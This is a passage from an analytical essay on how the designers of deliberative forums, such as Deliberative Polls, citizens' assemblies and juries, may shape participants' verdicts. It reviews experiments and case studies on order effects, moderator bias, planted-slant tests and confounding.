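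The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push or Drop first, not a detectable difference. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of the first study, too few for a fair comparison. Even so, the original gap between 70% and 28% should carry little weight until someone reproduces it. The order effect on judgments about the cases is much better supported.

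In a preregistered experiment reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected both groups overall, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. When each framing was analyzed separately, only the disaster wording significantly affected the philosophers. Laypeople also changed their answers when a question mentioned the swimmers an act would save instead of the fisherman it would kill. Wiegmann acknowledged in the discussion that this second result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The researchers concluded that nobody can tell by reflection alone which framings will not affect experts.

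A minute or two of thought is also a weak test of reflection that might last for months. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka wondered whether some intuitions shared across his profession come from the order in which its famous examples appeared. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had looked at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's final view. Their look was preliminary, but it leaves open the possibility that long work on a question gradually removes some order effects.

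### A disclosure check

In these experiments, people gave their judgments without knowing what had influenced them. Telling them might help. The philosopher John Christman, who writes about personal autonomy, has proposed a test along these lines. Roughly, an attitude is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it, provided nothing distorts this reflection. Feeling alienated means experiencing the attitude as foreign and wanting to be rid of it, which is stronger than having doubts about it.

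Asking participants whether the verdict is theirs requires more than their approval at the end of the process, because they also have to know how they came to their view. Designers could make this a disclosure check, in which they tell participants how their views were formed and then ask whether they still endorse them.

1. Before the environment opens, the designers write down the choices they made, the alternatives they rejected and any effects on the verdict that they know of. Someone who would dislike the likely verdict may add to this account.
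2. On the last day, each participant privately writes down a verdict and how sure he or she is of it, and keeps a copy.
3. Outsiders who had no part in the design explain the account to half the participants, drawn by lot. The other half hear a talk of the same length on an unrelated subject.
4. The outsiders ask everyone whether they still hold the verdict, whether it feels like their own, and whether they would have objected to anything had they known about it on the first day.
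5. The second half then hears the account too.

The lottery matters because some people change their answers merely when asked a second time. One panel will rarely be enough, so the designers would need to combine several. Suppose that three of thirty participants withdraw their verdicts and all three are among the fifteen who heard the account. Even if the account had no effect, there would be an 11% chance that all three withdrawals came from that group.

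The three questions in step 4 can have different answers. A participant may learn that the designers showed a film of dying fish on the first morning because people are most impressionable then. She may feel used and object to the process without disowning the verdict, because she still thinks that the film was accurate and that fish farming is wrong.

Disclosure works well for the swapped survey. When the experimenter shows her the slip, the participant sees the sentence she originally rated. Hall and colleagues explained the trick to everyone and thought the reversed opinions might otherwise have lasted. A participant might still decide she prefers the view she has just argued for. By Christman's test, that view could now be her own even though it began with a trick, and some people will think this too lenient.

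Order effects are harder, because disclosing them doesn't reveal to a respondent whether she was affected. Suppose that reading Push first only ever makes people more likely to rate Push and Switch as equivalent. Then of every 45 respondents who read Push first and rated the two as equivalent, 24 would have done so in either order and 21 would not. A respondent in this group who learns this has a 47% chance of being one of the 21. She can't find out by introspection, and no slip of paper records what she would have answered in the other order. Whether she would feel alienated from her judgment may depend mostly on how she feels about those odds.

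It is also unclear whether the information would make her judgment less dependent on order. Aaron Maltais, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, suggested explaining the order effect to philosophers and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, or might increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent with their first answer. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might still be wrong. A general warning about bias is a poor substitute, since philosophers who already knew about framing effects were just as susceptible to them.

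The proviso that nothing distorts the reflection is the weakest part of the test. Someone brainwashed into valuing paperclips could learn exactly how it was done and feel no alienation. Christman can answer that the brainwashing also damaged that person's ability to assess it. That seems right, but in an ordinary case somebody has to judge whether the participants' reflection is sound, and if the designers do so, the check is circular. Holding the disclosure elsewhere, with different staff and after a few days' rest, would reduce this problem but not solve it.

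### Asking again after people leave

Some influences work only while participants are in the setting, so the designers could ask them again after they leave. The longest record of such retesting comes from Bennington College, then a new women's college in Vermont. Converse describes in *Theodore Mead Newcomb* how Newcomb, a social psychologist who joined the faculty in 1934, followed students from wealthy and often deeply conservative families through college. They became steadily more liberal, and the change was greatest among the students who were most involved in college life and most respected by their peers.

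Newcomb was part of the environment he was measuring. He had joined the Socialist Party during the Depression, and at Bennington he helped to organise student political groups and a teachers' union. The faculty was uniformly non-conservative, and students tended to count their more liberal classmates as closer friends, according to 2008 class notes headed *The Biographical Consequences of Activism*, which summarise a chapter on the college from *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991). Newcomb considered and rejected the explanation that conservative students had simply dropped out. The Depression was also changing opinions outside the college, so the college's influence can't explain the whole shift.

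Around 1960, Newcomb went back to the same women, by then middle-aged. Their views had changed very little, and those who had become liberal at Bennington had kept their views as steadily as those who had arrived liberal. He and Duane Alwin were interviewing the women again when he died in 1984. If lasting two decades were enough to make a view someone's own, the views these women adopted at Bennington would easily qualify.

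But the political psychologist David Sears pointed out in 1990 that a view can last because its holder resists pressure or because she never meets any. A Bennington graduate could marry a liberal, keep up with her college friends and go twenty years without hearing a serious argument against her politics. She may have chosen those companions out of sincere conviction, but they would still have protected the view she left college with, however she came by it.

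The sociologist Doug McAdam had a better comparison group when he studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. According to the class notes, 212 of his subjects took part and 118 withdrew beforehand, and the two groups had looked similar on their application forms. Those who went were more politically active long afterwards, and in the years soon after the campaign, the most active were those who had stayed in touch with other volunteers. That contact may have kept them committed, or the most committed volunteers may have been more likely to stay in touch. Since the applicants weren't assigned at random to go or stay home, the two groups could also have differed in ways not recorded on the forms.

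Political views are fairly durable even in people who haven't been put through a special environment. Sears and Funk followed the party loyalties and ideology of 1,272 such people from 1940 to 1977 and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the first and last measurements.

The designers would learn more from retesting if they asked departing participants whom they expected to live and work with. Someone who returns to a fish-farming town and still thinks fish farming wrong has kept that view under pressure. If most people in her position give it up while those who join animal charities keep it, the people around them are probably sustaining the verdict. But a participant who gives in to her neighbours may have been right before she gave in, so a verdict that fades isn't necessarily one the designers planted.

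The persistence of a verdict also doesn't show whether the design influenced it. The opposite verdicts in the fish example could both last for decades if the members of each group stayed in touch with each other.

### What a complaint is worth

An investigator learns more from a specific complaint than from silence. Suppose that steered and unsteered environments are equally common, and that a participant makes a detailed, checkable complaint in 30% of the steered ones and 5% of the unsteered ones. A complaint then raises the probability of steering from 50% to 86%, while silence lowers it only to 42%. In the park, almost nobody suspected the survey, so 30% may be too high. If the rate were 10%, silence would lower the probability only to 49%, and the designers would learn almost nothing from it.

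A complaint that the facilitator cut off everyone who argued against the verdict is more credible from a participant who agrees with the verdict than from one who disagrees. Either way, the outsiders should check the claim against recordings. Participants' own copies of their early answers would also help, because nobody else can alter them.

The designers could measure how often steering leads to complaints by running a test environment with a deliberate bias, such as a reading list that omits the best study on one side. They could then carry out the disclosure check with an account that doesn't mention the bias, count how many participants object to the bias, and tell everyone the truth before they go home. If hardly anyone objects, the designers shouldn't cite a lack of complaints to defend the verdict from the real environment.

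## Changing one part at a time: Deliberative Polls

Participants can't tell what they would have concluded in a different setting, but designers can partly find out by randomly dividing people into similar groups and giving each group a version of the environment that differs in only one part. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from Deliberative Polls, weekend events that the political scientist James Fishkin devised to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it.

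### How a Deliberative Poll works

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, describe the usual steps.

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public about the issue and invite them to a weekend of discussion, for a fee.
2. Those who accept receive a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal.
3. At the event, the organisers assign them by lot to small groups. A trained moderator keeps each group civil and tries to make sure it considers every argument in the briefing.
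4. The groups agree on questions and put them to panels of experts or policymakers who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the original survey again.

Participants don't vote, so an early decision can't bind a later one as it did in the fish example. The result of the poll is the spread of their private answers at the end.

Opinions could also change over the same period for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a big news story. Some polls therefore include a comparison group, either people from the original sample who stayed at home or a fresh sample interviewed as the event ends. Neither is a true control group, because people who give up a weekend to discuss policy may differ from those who don't.

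America in One Room, a national event in the United States, used a lottery to assign people to an invited group or a control group (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). According to Participedia, an online record of such events, 2,741 people in the invited group completed the first survey, but only 526, about 19%, took part. Comparing those 526 with the control group brings back the problem that participants chose to attend. Comparing everyone in the invited group with the control group avoids that problem but dilutes the effect. If the weekend moved its participants by 10 points, the two groups would differ by only about 2. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants in a poll on five national issues still differed from a control group in how they voted a year later. Even a perfect comparison would measure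 only the effect of the whole weekend, and designers would need another experiment to learn whether the moderators or the briefing had caused it.

### What drawing lots can isolate

A second lottery, held among people who have already arrived, avoids bias from who chooses to attend. Designers can use it to vary several parts of the environment.

| Part | What the designers vary by lot | What the comparison can't reveal |
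|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Which studies people read, or in what order | The effect of a study that every version omits |
| Discussion | Whether people answer the survey before or after they talk | The effect of a briefing that everyone has read |
| Group composition | Whether a group is mixed or like-minded | The effect of leaving out a view that nobody present holds |
| Moderator | Who leads the group, or which way that person leans | The effect of a habit that all the moderators learned in training |

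The limits in the last column follow from how the comparison works. Let a group's average final opinion be Y = c + d + r, where c is the combined effect of everything the groups share, d is the effect of the part that varies, and r is chance. Subtracting one group's average from another's removes c. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes any slant in a shared briefing, because that slant is part of c.

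### One weekend in New Haven

In March 2002, Farrar and colleagues held a Deliberative Poll on two local issues around New Haven, Connecticut: whether to expand the regional airport, and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. They interviewed 1,032 people, of whom 133 came. Eight of the sixteen small groups, chosen by lot, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight took the topics in the reverse order, and on Sunday everyone returned to both.

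Participants answered the survey before the weekend, after the first session and at the end. In the table, scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score on revenue sharing means preferring voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to local control, and a positive score on the airport means preferring more passenger flights to none.

| Topic and group | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
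| Revenue sharing, discussed first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Revenue sharing, discussed second | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport, discussed first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, discussed second | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The middle column is the most useful because by then everyone had received the same briefing and had weeks to talk to friends and family, but only half had discussed each topic at the event. On revenue sharing, the groups that had discussed it had moved by 0.31 and the others had hardly moved, so the event caused most of the change. On the airport, both sets of groups had moved in the same direction, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think much of the airport shift happened at home, before the weekend began, but they can't separate the effect of reading the briefing from that of conversations at home.

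They suggest that discussion changed opinions less on the airport because people had already thought about it. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Two topics are too few to establish this, but notes to the published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* report a similar pattern across seven polls, with opinions changing less where participants knew more at the start (a correlation of −0.61). If this holds for moral questions, a protected environment will have most influence on unfamiliar ones, where people arrive without a settled view.

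The last column gives a rough test of whether the order of topics affected people's final views. It seems not to have affected their views on revenue sharing. On the airport, the groups that discussed it first moved 0.11 further than the others, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.2 either way, twice the average change in the whole sample. The margin is probably wider, because this calculation treats participants as independent even though they spent the weekend arguing with each other. The experiment therefore couldn't rule out a large effect of order. The two topics were also largely separate, whereas in the fish example each answer constrained the next.

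Farrar and colleagues also chose how to combine the survey answers into scores after seeing which way opinions had moved. That could exaggerate the overall change, though it doesn't obviously favor either order. Farrar registered the trial in 2016, fourteen years after the weekend, and the entry lists no public data, so outsiders can't easily try other ways of combining the answers.

Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes decide the outcome of a vote. Suppose a third of a group ranks three options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so the organiser can pick the winner by choosing which pair to put to a final vote. Such a cycle can't occur if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone likes them less the further they are from their own favourite. On revenue sharing, the largest share of participants whose rankings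 fitted one such line rose from 52% to 80% over the weekend. Discussion therefore seems to have made the final vote harder to manipulate. But Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have adopted the line that political elites use, and the briefing could have taught it to them.

The researchers had a practical reason for varying only the order. If they had also varied the kind of discussion, some groups would have had one the organisers considered worse, and fewer participants would have remained to represent the informed public. Designers of a protected environment face the same conflict. They could experiment in separate test runs and make the real run as good as they can.

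### Whether groups distort opinions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the idea that discussion improves opinions. Sunstein (2009) describes small groups of French citizens who liked their president and mildly distrusted American intentions on foreign aid. After talking to each other, they liked him more and distrusted the Americans far more. If discussion usually strengthens the views a group already shares, its conclusions may depend more on who was in the group than on the arguments they heard.

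Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for this pattern and two others in 21 Deliberative Polls. Their data covered 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They scored opinions from 0 to 1 and defined three kinds of change.

- *Homogenization* is a fall in the spread of opinion within a group.
- *Polarization* is a move of the group's average towards whichever end of the scale it was already nearer. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarized, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 has moderated.
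- *Domination* is a move of the average towards the initial views of the group's more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

They found none of these to be strong or routine. Opinions within groups tended to become slightly more alike, but the averages tended to move slightly towards moderation and away from the views of the advantaged. Siu, one of Fishkin's collaborators, likewise argues that in well-structured discussions, differences in skill and status don't lead to unequal influence.

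This is a good reply to Sunstein about events run in this way. Luskin and colleagues go further and argue that all three distortions should be common if social pressure were driving the changes, so their rarity suggests people were weighing the arguments. But their measures would also miss a slant that affected every group alike. Suppose a biased briefing raises every group's average support for banning fish farming by 0.1. A group that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.8 and counts as polarized, while a group that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.4 and counts as moderated. If equal numbers of groups start on each side of the midpoint, the average polarization is zero. The spread within each group doesn't change either, so there is no homogenization.

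*Beyond Polarization* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments and that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting changes. It also finds that different notions of argument quality relate differently to the outcome. An investigator trying to show that good arguments produced a verdict would therefore have to define a good argument, and the answer might depend on the definition.

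### Like-minded groups with and without rules

Sunstein's French groups had no trained moderator making them consider the other side. To test whether that mattered, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä surveyed people in Finland about immigration for *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015). They invited those with clearly permissive or restrictive views and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Participants with anti-immigrant views became more tolerant even when the rest of their group shared those views, and people learned similar amounts in both kinds of group.

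So mixed company wasn't necessary for opinions to soften. But both kinds of group followed the rules of a deliberative event and received the same information, so the comparison couldn't show whether the rules or the information were responsible.

Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund varied the discussion rules in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* They sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and had like-minded groups talk either freely or under deliberative rules. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"), likewise argue that discussion rules combined with moderation counteract polarization. Because the rules and moderation were combined, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

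Organisers can fairly take this as support for using rules. It is also direct evidence of design influence, since people with similar starting views ended with different ones because of how the designers told them to talk. The more moderate groups did not necessarily reason better. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, dispute the usual assumption that polarisation is suspicious and moderation desirable. If participants who mildly oppose fish farming learn that fish feel severe pain, they probably ought to oppose it more strongly.

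A preprint, *Deliberation and Polarization*, studied a decision closer to a moral verdict. Its 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The experimenters varied whether groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether they had to agree unanimously or take the middle proposal. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards benchmarks the researchers treated as fair, contrary to the prediction that like-minded groups become more extreme. But someone who thinks the participants owed the refugees everything, or nothing, would reject those benchmarks, so movement towards them isn't evidence that the groups reached a correct answer.

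Like-minded groups may have advantages too. In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund used an experiment with 207 people to study whether people who find disagreement hard can take part more easily in such groups. Mixed groups can intimidate some people into silence. Designers could have participants talk in both like-minded and mixed groups, and randomly assign which comes first to see whether the order changes the verdict.

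### Moderators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, introduced moderator bias on purpose. They asked 107 students in a political science class to choose their own course requirements. The students discussed the options in groups of about five and then voted, and the result was binding on the whole class. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned each group's moderator to stay neutral or speak up for one of the options.

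In groups with neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for three short papers and 17% for one short paper and a final paper. Support for the option with a final paper was 20.5 points higher where the moderator argued for it. In a separate vote on exams, 6% of students with neutral moderators wanted a final exam covering the whole course. Where the moderator favoured that exam, support for the popular alternative was 19.8 points lower. Moderators who backed an already popular option had less effect, partly because they had few students left to persuade.

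The students didn't know they were in an experiment. They could hear that a moderator had an opinion, but none objected to the process in person or in the anonymous evaluations. This fits the earlier warning against treating a lack of complaints as evidence that nobody steered the participants.

Each moderator endorsed an option and also argued for it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the moderators' authority from that of their arguments. If students learned something from a good argument, it would be too harsh to call the whole shift a bias. But each moderator's option was chosen by lot, so even a shift due entirely to good arguments depended on which arguments the organisers had supplied.

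Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found that differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. Deliberative Polls use moderators trained to be neutral, so neither result shows that Fishkin's moderators steer people. Organisers can check whether they do by randomly assigning several groups to each moderator and comparing the results.

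### Testing a check with a planted slant

Spada and Vreeland knew which groups had a biased moderator because they had planted the bias themselves. Planting a bias can show how often steered participants complain, and it can also test whether other checks work. For the second use, designers build a known bias into some test environments but not others, then give them all to investigators who don't know which are which. If the investigators miss the planted biases, nobody should rely on their report that the real environment is free of bias.

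Investigators may miss a slant because they have too few participants. Suppose they compare 35 people whose moderators favoured an option with 35 whose moderators stayed neutral, and the slant raises support from 17% to 37.5%, as in the vote on papers. They would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. With 70 people on each side, they would find one about 80% of the time, but they would need more people if members of the same group influenced each other.

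The kind of slant matters too, because a comparison between moderators could reveal one who argues openly for a ban on fish farming but not a study missing from everybody's reading list. The designers should plant slants of several sizes in the briefing, the schedule and the choice of experts, as well as in the moderation. They also need the untouched environments to expose an investigator who catches every planted slant by reporting bias everywhere. Afterwards they should discard any verdict from a slanted run.

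Designers can plant only the biases they have thought of, which limits what a good score on these tests can show. Having critics of the environment choose some of the biases would help.

### Eight polls in Texas

Repeating a poll can show whether the first result was a fluke. Eight Texas electric utilities held Deliberative Polls between 1996 and 1998 to learn how their customers wanted them to meet future demand for power. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, according to The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013). *What Texans want from their electric utility* reports that the trends were very consistent across utilities that served quite different parts of the public, and links the polls to nearly $200 million of new renewable projects.

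One persuasive speaker, an odd sample or a story in that week's news could explain the result of one poll, but probably not similar results in all eight. The method was reliable in the sense that it gave much the same answer with new participants.

Repeating a poll can't remove an influence that is the same every time. Suppose the briefings made renewable energy look cheaper than it was and added 15 points to its support in every poll, while chance moved each result by about 4 points. Averaging eight polls would reduce the chance error to about 1.4 points (4 divided by the square root of 8) but leave the 15 points, so the organisers would become more confident in a wrong estimate.

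Some evidence from Texas counts against deliberate steering. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* reports that staff from the utilities and the state regulator served as experts and small-group moderators. If these staff had steered participants, they would presumably have steered them towards the results their employers expected, but *Listening to Customers* reports that neither the utilities nor the regulators had anticipated the actual results. Their surprise is weaker evidence against an accidental slant, because a badly worded briefing can sway participants without anyone expecting it to.

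Critics can also point out that the people who evaluate the method are often those who run it. Fishkin directed the Houston poll in the Texas series (UT Austin, *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources*, 1998) and co-wrote the New Haven study and *Deliberative Distortions?*. Luskin, Crow and colleagues' *Report on the Deliberative Poll on “Vermont’s Energy Future”*, which covers a later energy poll, states that Deliberative Polling is his trade mark and that any fees support research. None of this makes the findings wrong, and few people outside the team would have had the means to run so many events. But it means that the same people repeatedly decide what counts as a balanced briefing.

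The organisers respond by sharing that decision with people who disagree with one another. Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for an event on reforming American democracy, but remarks that political scientists are hardly the final authority. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, which defends such polls, accepts that people must keep questioning whether the conditions are good and cites the New Haven experiment as part of that work. A politically mixed panel should catch a briefing that favours one party, but its members may share a blind spot, and so may every later panel the same organisers recruit. To find out whether they do, somebody else would have to choose the experts and write the briefing.

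## Three citizens' assemblies on the same question

Between 2004 and 2007, British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly much the same question about how voters should elect their legislature. Each assembly had its own staff and teachers, and its members were ordinary people who spent most of a year on the question. The three assemblies recommended different systems. This could reflect the organisers' influence, but it could also reflect differences among the participants and places.

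The members had to choose among unfamiliar electoral systems, chiefly these:

- *First past the post.* Each district elects one representative, whichever candidate gets the most votes. A party can win most of the seats with well under half the vote.
- *Mixed member proportional (MMP).* Some representatives win local districts, and others come from party lists. The list seats make up for distortions in the district results.
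- *Single transferable vote (STV).* Each district elects several representatives, and voters rank the candidates. Candidates from the same party compete with each other, which weakens party leaders.

### What the assemblies did

| | British Columbia | Netherlands | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | about 140 | 104 |
| Period | January to November 2004 | 2006 | autumn 2006 to 2007 |
| Existing system | First past the post | Proportional, with party lists | First past the post |
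| Recommendation | STV | Keep the lists, but change how people vote for parties and candidates | MMP |
| Outcome | 57% support in a 2005 referendum that required 60%, then 39% in 2009 | Not adopted | 37% support in a 2007 referendum |

The fullest account of the first assembly is Lang's *But is it For Real?* (2007). Lang, a sociologist, attended all but one of its weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of the members. Staff wrote to 200 randomly chosen voters in each of the province's 79 districts, and about 7.5% said they were interested. After information meetings, staff drew one man and one woman from each district out of a hat. The draw produced no Aboriginal members, so the chair added two places for them. Members were therefore only roughly a random sample. They tended to like learning, and they took part in community groups more than most people did.

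The assembly's members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems. Two political scientists, Kenneth Carty and Campbell Sharman, wrote the curriculum and gave most of the lectures, and graduate students led small discussion groups. David Farrell, who had written the textbook, was a guest lecturer. The members then held 50 public hearings around the province before deliberating for six weekends in the autumn.

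At the first of those weekends, each small group named its three most important values and its least important one. The assembly settled on local representation, proportionality and voter choice. Every group ranked strong majority government last, which removed the main argument for the existing system. Members then designed an STV system and an MMP system and chose STV by 123 votes to 31. The next day, 97% voted to recommend it to the public.

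French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, describes much the same process in Ontario, where members attended lectures from academic staff, held 41 public hearings and then deliberated for about six weekends. The votes in both Canadian assemblies were generally lopsided. Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues (2011) compare all three assemblies in *When Citizens Decide* and report that participants in the Netherlands also spent almost a year on the task.

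### Why the recommendations might have differed

Fournier and colleagues surveyed the members, and French quotes their explanation that the two Canadian assemblies differed because "their members valued different objectives". This fits what Lang heard in British Columbia, where many members thought that parties had too much power. STV gives voters more control over which of a party's candidates win.

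But people may adjust their stated values to suit a system they already prefer. In *Designing Deliberative Democracy*, a review of an earlier book on British Columbia, Snider (2008) points out that members who had studied electoral systems for months could easily work out which values favoured which system. He complains that the researchers never tested whether members had adjusted their stated values in this way.

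Even sincere answers wouldn't rule out influence from the assembly's design. If a lecturer made local representation seem vital and members then chose the system that best protects it, their values would explain their choice, but the lecturer would still have shaped it. Asking about values before the first lecture would help, but most of the members Lang interviewed hadn't known that other electoral systems existed, so they had few relevant opinions to record.

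The existing voting systems help explain why the Dutch assembly differed from the Canadian ones, since Dutch voters already had proportional representation, but not why British Columbia and Ontario differed, since both had first past the post. Recent history might explain that difference. British Columbia's Liberals won the most votes in 1996 but lost the election, and in 2001 they took 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. French notes that Ontario had seen nothing so dramatic. But either STV or MMP would have made such results less likely, so this history explains the wish for change better than the choice of STV.

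The assemblies' instructions could also have affected their conclusions. British Columbia's written mandate didn't say whether members could recommend a larger legislature, and the staff told them to keep to 79 seats. This made MMP harder to accept, because if 30 of the 79 seats went to party lists, only 49 districts would remain and the average district would grow by about 60%. The province's two largest districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members told Lang afterwards that the 79-seat limit had probably biased the process towards STV.

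The ruling probably wasn't decisive on its own, because STV enlarges districts too. For MMP to win, 47 of the 123 STV supporters would have had to change sides. In Spada and Vreeland's classroom experiment, a moderator who argued for an option raised its support by about 20 points. Removing a shift of that size would leave STV ahead by roughly 91 to 63. But the staff had most of a year to influence the members, so their effect could have been larger than that of a moderator in a single classroom discussion.

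### How much the staff mattered in British Columbia

In a later chapter, *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, Lang (2008) distinguishes three ways control of an agenda can shape a decision. Organisers can keep a problem out of the discussion, leave out a possible solution, or choose a way of deciding that distorts what people want.

The limit of 79 seats ruled out a possible solution. The small groups' reports may have distorted what members wanted, because each group had to agree on its top three preferences and minority views were left out. Members who cared about the representation of women also struggled to get it properly discussed, and one described the subject as practically taboo. The staff hadn't brought in anyone to make the case for it, though they hadn't banned the subject.

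The staff also recommended designing STV first, because it needed only about five decisions, compared with 15 or 16 for MMP, and they thought an early success would encourage people. Members finished STV in a weekend and went home pleased. The next weekend, they struggled to agree on any part of MMP and left the design incomplete. This autumn schedule may have strengthened a preference for STV, but it came too late to have created most of it. Snider says the big shift from MMP to STV had already happened over the summer, when the assembly wasn't in session and members were debating on a private website.

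Lang nevertheless concludes that the decision was the members' own. They did extra research and shared it, and argued over meals and in the bar as well as in sessions. They also rejected some of what the staff taught them. A lecture had presented stable government as the great virtue of first past the post, and members replied that a stable government could impose its will on people who didn't like it. Some facilitators dismissed this as a semantic quibble, but Lang thought it was substantive.

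Protecting members from lobbying also had a drawback. Politicians stayed away from the learning and deliberation weekends, so members never had to defend their low opinion of parties to anyone who worked in one. When a political candidate questioned one member about STV after the decision, the member realised she had only considered it as a voter. Lang doubts that hearing from politicians would have changed the result, but a setting designed to keep out manipulation can also exclude the people best placed to find a mistake.

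French is more sceptical about the teaching. He thinks the staff couldn't help bringing their own values and intellectual commitments to the job, though he doesn't accuse them of bad faith. At the first meeting, Carty gave a lecture called "Our Adversarial Political System", in which he told members that first past the post forces choices into a simplistic for-or-against framework, while consensual systems allow as many opinions as possible into the legislature. An observer who sat in on a discussion group that day found members already sympathetic to a less adversarial politics.

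This is reasonable evidence that the staff helped turn members against first past the post. It is much weaker evidence that they led members to STV, because MMP also gives smaller parties a voice. French would need to show that the teaching favoured STV over MMP, but Lang's interviewees said that the staff had not revealed a preference.

The assembly's way of working may have had a similar effect. On the first morning, before Carty's lecture, members agreed on rules for treating each other with respect. By September, they prized working by consensus and disliked a presenter who brashly said that the winner should take all. People who have spent months cooperating may come to favour institutions that reward cooperation. Participants in a protected environment could come to prefer moral views that compromise between opposing positions, whatever the arguments for those views.

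According to French, *When Citizens Decide* finds no perceptible bias in how staff presented the options. But Fournier and colleagues concede that it is "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all", since members began with almost no knowledge of the subject. Three of the five authors had helped to teach the assemblies they were assessing: Carty in British Columbia, Henk van der Kolk in the Netherlands and Jonathan Rose in Ontario. Although they knew the process intimately, they were badly placed to judge their own influence. French regrets that they never studied the academic director.

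The organisers reply that an all-party committee had to approve the senior appointments in British Columbia, and that staff refused to say which system they preferred, even when members asked. They also note that the assembly rejected MMP, which several expert panels had recommended for Canada and most of the public presenters had supported, so if the staff had wanted to lead members to the conventional expert answer, they failed.

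The last reply is good evidence that members didn't simply defer to received opinion, but it doesn't rule out unintended influence from these teachers. Members' belief that they decided for themselves is weaker evidence, because people are poor at detecting what influences their views. Lang would give members a say in any procedural ruling that affects the outcome, such as the limit on seats. Irish assemblies partly do this. Saintraint reports that their members hold advisory positions alongside experts, though the chair and secretary still decide when to involve members in higher-level decisions.

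### Why the comparison can't settle it

French asks whether any other representative group in British Columbia, with the same teaching, would have chosen STV, and whether any other group in Ontario would have chosen MMP. Nobody knows, because each province held only one assembly.

Let an assembly's result be *V = p + d + r*, where *p* is the effect of the people and the place they live in, *d* is the effect of the design, and *r* is chance. The difference between British Columbia and Ontario is then

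(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

The votes show only the combined effect of the people and the design. Two explanations fit them equally well. One is that British Columbians distrusted parties more, and any competent staff would have led them to STV. The other is that the two populations wanted much the same things, and the limit on seats made the difference. The people and the design changed together, so nobody can separate their effects, a problem called confounding. The lotteries in Deliberative Polls avoid this problem by making *p* equal on average. Adding the Dutch assembly doesn't solve it, because both the people and the design were different there too.

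The designs weren't independent either. Lang says the Dutch organisers modelled their assembly closely on British Columbia's, and Snider says both later assemblies cited British Columbia's as a model. Caruana (2013), in *What Have Citizens’ Assemblies Done for Me Lately?*, adds that elites set the scope, mandate and broad structure of all three.

Borrowing makes it somewhat more likely that the differences came from people and places, because it made the designs more alike. But it also makes agreement less informative. Both Canadian assemblies rejected first past the post. This may be because informed Canadians don't want it, but it could equally be because both assemblies recruited people willing to spend a year on electoral reform and had them work by consensus.

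### Two juries in Manchester

Two citizens' juries held in January 2016 come closer to answering French's question. The jurors considered whether a health service body should be allowed to create new records from patients' existing ones, for purposes such as research. Tully's *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* describes how the organisers filled both juries from one pool of 355 eligible applicants, matching each to the census and to national opinion on privacy. Seventeen people completed each three-day jury. The second jury met a week after the first, with the same question, programme, facilitators and five expert witnesses.

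The organisers ran the process twice "in order to validate outcomes", according to the Health eResearch Centre's *Health Data on Trial* (2016). On the broad question of whether to create the records, 33 of the 34 jurors were in favour at the end. The two juries also gave very similar reasons for deciding who should have access to them.

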